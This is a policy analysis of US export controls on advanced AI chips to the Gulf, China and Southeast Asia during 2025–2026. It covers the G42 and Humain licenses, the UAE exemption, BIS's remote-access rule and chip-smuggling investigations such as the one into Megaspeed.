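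On November 19, 2025, the administration authorized G42 and Humain to buy the equivalent of up to 35,000 GB300s each, according to the US Commerce Department's *Statement on UAE and Saudi Chip Exports*. Both companies had to meet "rigorous security and reporting requirements", which the department did not publish. The department wrote that BIS was "engaging with the companies" about the requirements, so some details may still have been unsettled when it announced the approvals.

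The chip counts in these licenses are not directly comparable. A GB300 is many times as powerful as an A100, so G42's 35,000 chips represent several times as much computing power as Microsoft's 60,400 "A100 equivalents". G42's approval covered about a third of the 100,000 chips a year that the May framework had envisaged for it. *U.S. Clears Nvidia AI Chip Exports to Saudi Humain and UAE's G42*, a page on the news aggregator Particle.news, reports that Humain planned to deploy about 600,000 Nvidia chips in Saudi Arabia. Humain's approval covered about 6 percent of that number, though its plan was not for a single year.

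### Leverage over Chinese ties, or a trade for investment

The case for using licenses as leverage is that if the best chips come only from US companies, Washington can attach conditions that buyers will accept. CSIS judged that this strategy had "for now, proven effective" in the UAE, since G42 had sold its Chinese stakes, removed Huawei's equipment and tightened security to get H100s. Emirati officials told CSIS that America's technological lead was the main reason they were willing to separate from China in AI. G42 was also under pressure from a possible Entity List designation and wanted Microsoft's money. But without the license requirement, it could have bought H100s while keeping its Chinese partners.

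The influence did not extend far beyond G42. In February 2024 the state-owned telecoms company e& signed a new agreement with Huawei that covered data centers. CSIS notes that, as of 2021, e& owned 40 percent of Khazna, the company building Microsoft's sites. One senior Emirati strategist called a complete break with China "anathema". The study also relies heavily on interviews with officials and executives who wanted more licenses, some of whom the UAE embassy suggested.

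Views differed on whether the leverage would last. A Microsoft executive argued that American systems would lock the UAE in because switching would be costly. CSIS was skeptical, noting that G42 already used chips from Cerebras and had a partnership with Qualcomm. But both are American companies subject to US export controls, so buying from them makes G42 less dependent on Nvidia without making it less dependent on the US government.

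Critics of the 2025 deals argue that the administration gave this advantage away. *American National Security for Sale*, a report by the Democratic staff of the Senate Banking Committee, points out that four days before the January 2025 inauguration, a company linked to Sheikh Tahnoon agreed to pay $500 million for 49 percent of World Liberty Financial, the Trump family's cryptocurrency business. It lists the end of the AI Diffusion Rule, the May agreement and G42's November license among ten later decisions that benefited the UAE. The report is partisan, and the order of events does not prove that the investment bought the licenses. Humain received the same allowance on the same day as G42, which suggests that a wider Gulf policy was at least part of the reason.

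Investment was also openly part of that policy. FDD describes the May agreements as chip sales in exchange for Gulf investment in American AI. *U.S. AI Statecraft*, from Georgetown University's research center CSET, adds the commercial aim of putting US technology companies at the center of both countries' AI plans. The Middle East Institute's *US Authorizes Chips for the UAE Saudi Arabia* (2026) calls the approach "Compute Diplomacy" and treats the November approvals as a regulatory precedent.

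The two administrations differed mainly in the order of the bargain. In 2023 and 2024 Washington withheld large shipments while G42 cut its Chinese ties, and then licensed chips for a site run by Microsoft. In 2025 it promised hundreds of thousands of chips first and settled the conditions afterward, which weakened its bargaining position, though it kept some leverage by releasing the chips slowly and in much smaller numbers than it had announced. CSIS had advised supporting Microsoft's projects while remaining cautious about the UAE's wider ambitions, and the direct license for G42 went further than that. The license conditions are secret, so outsiders cannot tell whether G42 had to cut more of its Chinese ties in return.

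## The UAE exemption and the renewed country list in 2026

In 2026 BIS relaxed its policy on selling some AI chips to China, exempted several of the UAE's main buyers from the license requirement, and then restored the 2023 country list with five additions.

### Direct sales to China

On January 15, 2026, the Bureau of Industry and Security stopped presuming denial for certain chip exports to China and Macau and began reviewing them case by case. Its *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) covers chips with a total processing performance below 21,000 and a memory bandwidth below 6,500 gigabytes per second, such as Nvidia's H200 and AMD's MI325X. The H100 also qualifies, since the H200 is essentially an H100 with more and faster memory. The GB300s that the administration authorized for G42 and Humain in November 2025 are too powerful to qualify.

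The exporter must show that the sale will not delay orders from US customers, and its shipments of a product to China and Macau may not exceed half of what it ships for use in the United States. An independent US laboratory must test the chips before they leave the country. The buyer must screen its own customers, and the exporter must give BIS a list of remote users who are based in, or have owners in, China, Russia, Iran and five other places.

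This weakens one argument for controlling chip exports to third countries. BIS had extended the license requirement to the Gulf to protect a near-total ban on sales to China, but it might now approve an H100 for a buyer in Shanghai. A diverted H100 therefore gives China a chip it could in principle buy lawfully. The argument still holds for Blackwell chips such as the GB300, because BIS still presumes denial for them. Smuggling would also let buyers of older chips avoid the volume limit, the testing and the customer checks.

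BIS kept the presumption of denial for Chinese-owned companies outside China and for chips sent to China from third countries. A Chinese company could therefore have a better chance of getting H200s for a data center in Shanghai than for one in Riyadh. BIS did not explain the difference, but direct exports from the United States are easier to count and test.

### The headquarters test after the AI Diffusion Rule

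By the spring of 2026, exporters were asking BIS whether it still enforced the 2023 headquarters test, which requires a license for sales to Chinese-owned companies wherever they operate. The doubt came from the AI Diffusion Rule, which had moved the test for the most powerful chips into the same section of the regulations as its new worldwide license requirement. When BIS announced in May 2025 that it would not enforce the worldwide requirement, a seller could conclude that the test was suspended too. On that reading, a Chinese-owned company in Singapore could buy H100s without a license, although the test still applied to weaker chips.

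The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) rejected that reading on May 31, writing in its *Guidance Regarding Enforcement of License Requirements for Advanced Computing Items* (2026) that the test predated the AI Diffusion Rule and had remained in force. It allowed data center operators otherwise complying with the regulations to keep using and servicing the chips they already had "until further notice from BIS". NTD's *US Takes Step to Halt Nvidia AI Chip Shipments to Chinese Firms* reported that it was unclear how many chips exporters had shipped during the intervening year. The confusion mattered less in the Gulf, where sellers needed a license for any buyer, than in Southeast Asian countries that were not on the 2023 list.

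### The July exemption for the UAE

The UAE's partial exemption took effect on July 10. BIS published the terms in the Federal Register as *Enhanced Favorable Treatment for the United Arab Emirates*. BIS removed the UAE from Country Group D:4, the missile technology group that had put it on the 2023 list, and from D:3, which covers chemical and biological concerns. It also added the UAE to A:5, a group of favored countries.

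Under the 2023 rule, either leaving D:4 or joining A:5 would have ended the license requirement, so BIS kept a separate one for the UAE. For the second tier of chips, it named the country in the regulation. For the most powerful chips, it announced that it would continue to enforce the AI Diffusion Rule's worldwide requirement against UAE buyers. Emirati officials got the better country group they had asked for, but most companies in the UAE still needed a license to receive advanced AI chips.

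The exemption depends on a list of approved recipients:

| Approved recipient | License-free AI chips | Wider access to other controlled goods |
|---|---|---|
| UAE government agencies, including the armed forces | Yes | Yes |
| G42 and Core42 | Yes, until April 6, 2027 | No |
| Amazon, Apple, Google, Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI, Oracle and xAI, with their subsidiaries | Yes | Yes |

The wider access comes through a license exception called Strategic Trade Authorization, which covers some military items, satellites and industrial technology. American AI companies can use it to bring in security equipment, such as thermal cameras, for their data centers.

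Both the final recipient and every end user of the chips must be on the list. An unlisted dealer in Dubai can act as a purchaser or intermediary, but cannot keep the chips or sell them to an unlisted company. Government agencies are approved, but that approval does not cover government contractors or state-owned companies, which include many of the UAE's largest businesses.

G42's position improved the most. The November 2025 authorization had capped its purchases, but the July list has no quantity limit and no published security conditions specific to G42. The list also names Core42, G42's cloud computing subsidiary.

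BIS requires both companies to apply for approval again if they "fail to become U.S. companies" by April 6, 2027. BIS did not define this phrase, so it is unclear whether moving a headquarters would be enough or whether ownership would also have to change. The list also makes both approvals expire automatically on that date unless BIS gives notice otherwise, so G42 might need BIS to act before then to keep its access, even if it became a U.S. company in time.

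Other companies can ask to join the list. The Commerce Secretary has 30 days to decide, after consulting the Secretary of State and the president's national security adviser. Under the 2024 validated end-user program, a larger group of four departments was to review data centers. BIS also promised to "favorably review" license applications involving MGX, an Abu Dhabi investment company focused on AI, for chips and servers going to the UAE. MGX still needs a license, and BIS has published no similar promise for other unlisted UAE buyers.

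### BIS's reasons and the objections

BIS justified the exemption mainly by the UAE's value as a military and commercial partner. It cited cooperation against Iran and armed groups allied with it, the country's 2024 designation as a Major Defense Partner, and its role in Operation Epic Fury, the 2026 US military campaign against Iran. It also called the UAE the largest US trading partner in the Middle East and valued Emirati direct investment in the United States at over $1 trillion.

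BIS addressed the risk of diversion by writing that the UAE had become a regional leader in controlling strategic trade. BIS keeps an export control officer in the country to work with local authorities on monitoring sensitive goods. These safeguards are relevant, but BIS's explanation did not mention China, and diversion to China was the reason for the 2023 requirement. The explanation also did not discuss G42's former Chinese suppliers or the unconfirmed report that the company had passed missile-related technology to Huawei.

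Democrats in Congress have objected to earlier concessions on grounds that could also apply to the exemption. The Democratic staff of the Senate Banking Committee pointed to the stake in World Liberty Financial that a company linked to Sheikh Tahnoon agreed to buy. Tahnoon chairs G42 and MGX, and in 2025 MGX used World Liberty's digital currency to invest $2 billion in the cryptocurrency exchange Binance.

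None of this proves that the US granted the exemption in return for the investments, and the military partnership is another possible explanation. But while the equal treatment of G42 and Saudi Arabia's Humain in November 2025 had suggested a wider Gulf policy, in July BIS exempted G42 by name and gave Humain nothing comparable.

### The other Gulf states

After the July rule, suppliers still need licenses to ship advanced AI chips to Saudi Arabia, Qatar, Kuwait, Bahrain and Oman. Humain's November 2025 authorization did not exempt other Saudi buyers or cover unlimited future orders.

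The difference also affects American companies. A supplier can ship chips to Microsoft's own data center in Abu Dhabi without a license, but needs one to ship them to a Microsoft data center in Riyadh. This gives US cloud companies a reason to build in the UAE even if the customer is in Saudi Arabia.

### Central Asia and the Caucasus

The Central Asian republics and the three Caucasus countries had the same presumption of approval as the Gulf states but much smaller data center plans.

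A large project could still get approval under the requirement, as one in Armenia did. In June 2025 the American company Firebird announced a $500 million AI data center there with Nvidia and the Armenian government, and that November it announced that the US had approved exports of Nvidia's Blackwell chips for the project. The approval covered that project and did not exempt other Armenian buyers.

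In November 2025, Kazakhstan announced an agreement with Nvidia worth up to $2 billion. Such an agreement sets out what the parties hope to trade, but each shipment of controlled chips still requires a license, as does any purchase of these chips by a data center in Uzbekistan.

### The November rule

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) replaced the unenforced worldwide requirement on November 19. Its *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026) formally rescinded the AI Diffusion Rule and added new controls. BIS refers to AI as "Super Intelligence" throughout the rule, following an executive order that changed the government's terminology. According to BIS's *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026), the Treasury Department and the National Security Council wrote the rule and directed BIS to issue it.

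The requirement for countries in D:1, D:4 and D:5 is back in the regulations, as Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) explains. Since May 2025 it had depended on BIS's announcements about which parts of the worldwide requirement it would enforce. BIS also kept the worldwide reach of the foreign direct product rule for AI chips. A chip made in Taiwan therefore stays under US jurisdiction wherever it goes, although whether it needs a license depends on the destination, the buyer and the use.

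BIS added Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, describing them as having a "higher-than-normal risk of diversion". It can add more countries in the same way, without first moving them into one of the country groups. This fixes a weakness of the 2023 list, which left out Malaysia and Singapore.

US-headquartered companies and their subsidiaries do not need a license in the five new countries if the supplier meets reporting requirements. BIS did not offer this exclusion in the countries already on the list. Google can therefore receive chips without a license in Malaysia but not in Kazakhstan, even though BIS added Malaysia specifically because of diversion.

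The UAE's approved list appears to survive, since BIS created it in a separate rule and does not mention the UAE in its summary of the November changes. It is less clear whether the destination requirement still covers unlisted UAE buyers. In July, BIS based that requirement for the most powerful chips on the worldwide provision it has now repealed, and the restored country groups do not cover the UAE because it is no longer in D:4. Unless the amended regulation names the UAE for those chips, as it already did for the second tier, unlisted buyers could fall outside the requirement. That would reverse the policy BIS stated in July, so exporters would be unwise to assume it without checking the new wording.

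### Remote access

The November rule also restricts the renting of computing power by controlling the chips that go into the data center. BIS had asked about such rentals in 2023 but left them uncontrolled. It had taken the position in 2009 and again in 2014 that providing computing power through the cloud was not subject to the EAR, according to *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026), an alert from the law firm Wiley Rein.

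A supplier needs a license if it knows that the chips will go into a data center that provides more than 12 million TPP to companies with a headquarters or ultimate parent in Macau or a D:5 country. An H100 has a TPP of about 15,800, so the threshold is:

12,000,000 ÷ 15,800 ≈ 760 H100s

That is about a ninth of the computing power that Microsoft accumulated in the UAE under its Biden-era licenses. A Chinese university or small company could still rent a few hundred H100s, but a large Chinese AI developer would quickly reach the threshold. BIS counts data centers that share work across a network together, so an operator cannot avoid the threshold by spreading one customer's work over several connected sites. Morrison Foerster identifies the threshold and this counting method as key issues for industry comments, which are due by January 19, 2027.

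The control still applies after the chips are delivered. If a data center in Riyadh buys chips for Saudi customers and later rents more than the threshold amount to Chinese companies, its owner or operator needs a license for the change. Data centers that were already above the threshold have 90 days, until February 17, 2027, to obtain a license or "face future export restrictions". BIS exempted commercial recommendation systems, such as those that suggest products in an online store.

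BIS reviews these applications case by case, but it presumes denial when a Chinese-owned company wants to buy the chips for its own foreign data center. A Chinese developer therefore has a better chance of approval as a tenant than as an owner. This makes some sense because an independent operator can cut off a tenant, but it also makes the operator's honesty and customer checks more important.

The remote access control also covers the UAE's approved buyers. BIS wrote in July that approval did not override the restrictions in part 744 of the regulations, which are based on use or on the end user, and it put the new control in that part. G42 could therefore receive H100s for its own work without a license, but its supplier would need one if the supplier knew that G42 would rent more than the threshold amount to a Chinese company.

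### Where diversion happened

The public evidence of diversion since 2023 mainly involves Southeast Asia. In August 2025 federal prosecutors in California charged two people with illegally exporting AI chips to China, allegedly using freight companies in Singapore and Malaysia. That November, prosecutors in Florida charged four people in a case involving shipments through Malaysia and Thailand.

The Department of Commerce and Department of Justice (2026) wrote in a joint statement that prosecutors had charged 17 defendants in six chip-smuggling investigations under the Trump administration. The alleged shipments were worth billions of dollars in total. The departments did not break the cases down by route, and the places where investigators found evidence may differ from those where most smuggling took place.

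In 2025 the Center for a New American Security estimated that between 10,000 and several hundred thousand AI chips were smuggled into China in 2024, with a median estimate of 140,000. Even the low end would be a substantial quantity, but the range is too wide to show whether the 2023 rule reduced smuggling.

The largest publicly known inquiry concerns Megaspeed, a data center company based in Singapore. CyberScoop's *Commerce moves to place new restrictions on sale of AI chips abroad* (2026) cites reports of $12 billion in chip deals between Megaspeed and Nvidia, and some of the chips may have gone to China. According to the joint statement, the Commerce Department began investigating in 2024 and asked Nvidia for its sales records in May 2025. The next month Nvidia stopped selling to the company, and US and Singaporean officials inspected its premises.

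Stanciuc (2026), in *Commerce halted its Megaspeed probe after Nvidia's lawyer stepped in*, relays a New York Times report that the Commerce Department's inquiry stalled after Nvidia's lawyer intervened. But the Commerce and Justice departments describe an orderly transfer in which Justice took the lead in a criminal investigation, and they do not mention the lawyer. There were no public charges as of December 1, according to Public Trust Tracker's *Commerce Department's Megaspeed export-control inquiry and its transfer to the Justice Department* (2026).

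On November 23, BIS moved to put Megaspeed and six other companies in Singapore, Malaysia and Thailand on the Entity List. Suppliers now need a license to send them any item subject to the EAR, and BIS reviews applications with a presumption of denial. Bot Mutiny's *Megaspeed Added to U.S. Entity List by Commerce* (2026) points out that BIS based the decision on a "significant risk" of diversion and did not state that any had occurred.

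Three days later the Financial Times reported that Nvidia had instructed the companies that build servers with its chips to stop deliveries to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore and Thailand. The Straits Times' *Nvidia halts server shipments to four South-east Asian countries, including Singapore* (2026) adds that it was unclear whether the halt was temporary. Nvidia went further than BIS required, since a supplier can still ship with a license. The halt shows that Nvidia had become more cautious, but it is not evidence of where chips had leaked.

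The 2023 list therefore missed the countries that appear most often in the public cases. None of these cases involved shipping chips through the Gulf or Central Asia. The license requirement may have pushed smugglers toward countries where they could buy chips without a license, or those regions may never have been major routes. The large electronics trade in Malaysia and Singapore gave smugglers good reason to use those countries even without restrictions on the Gulf.
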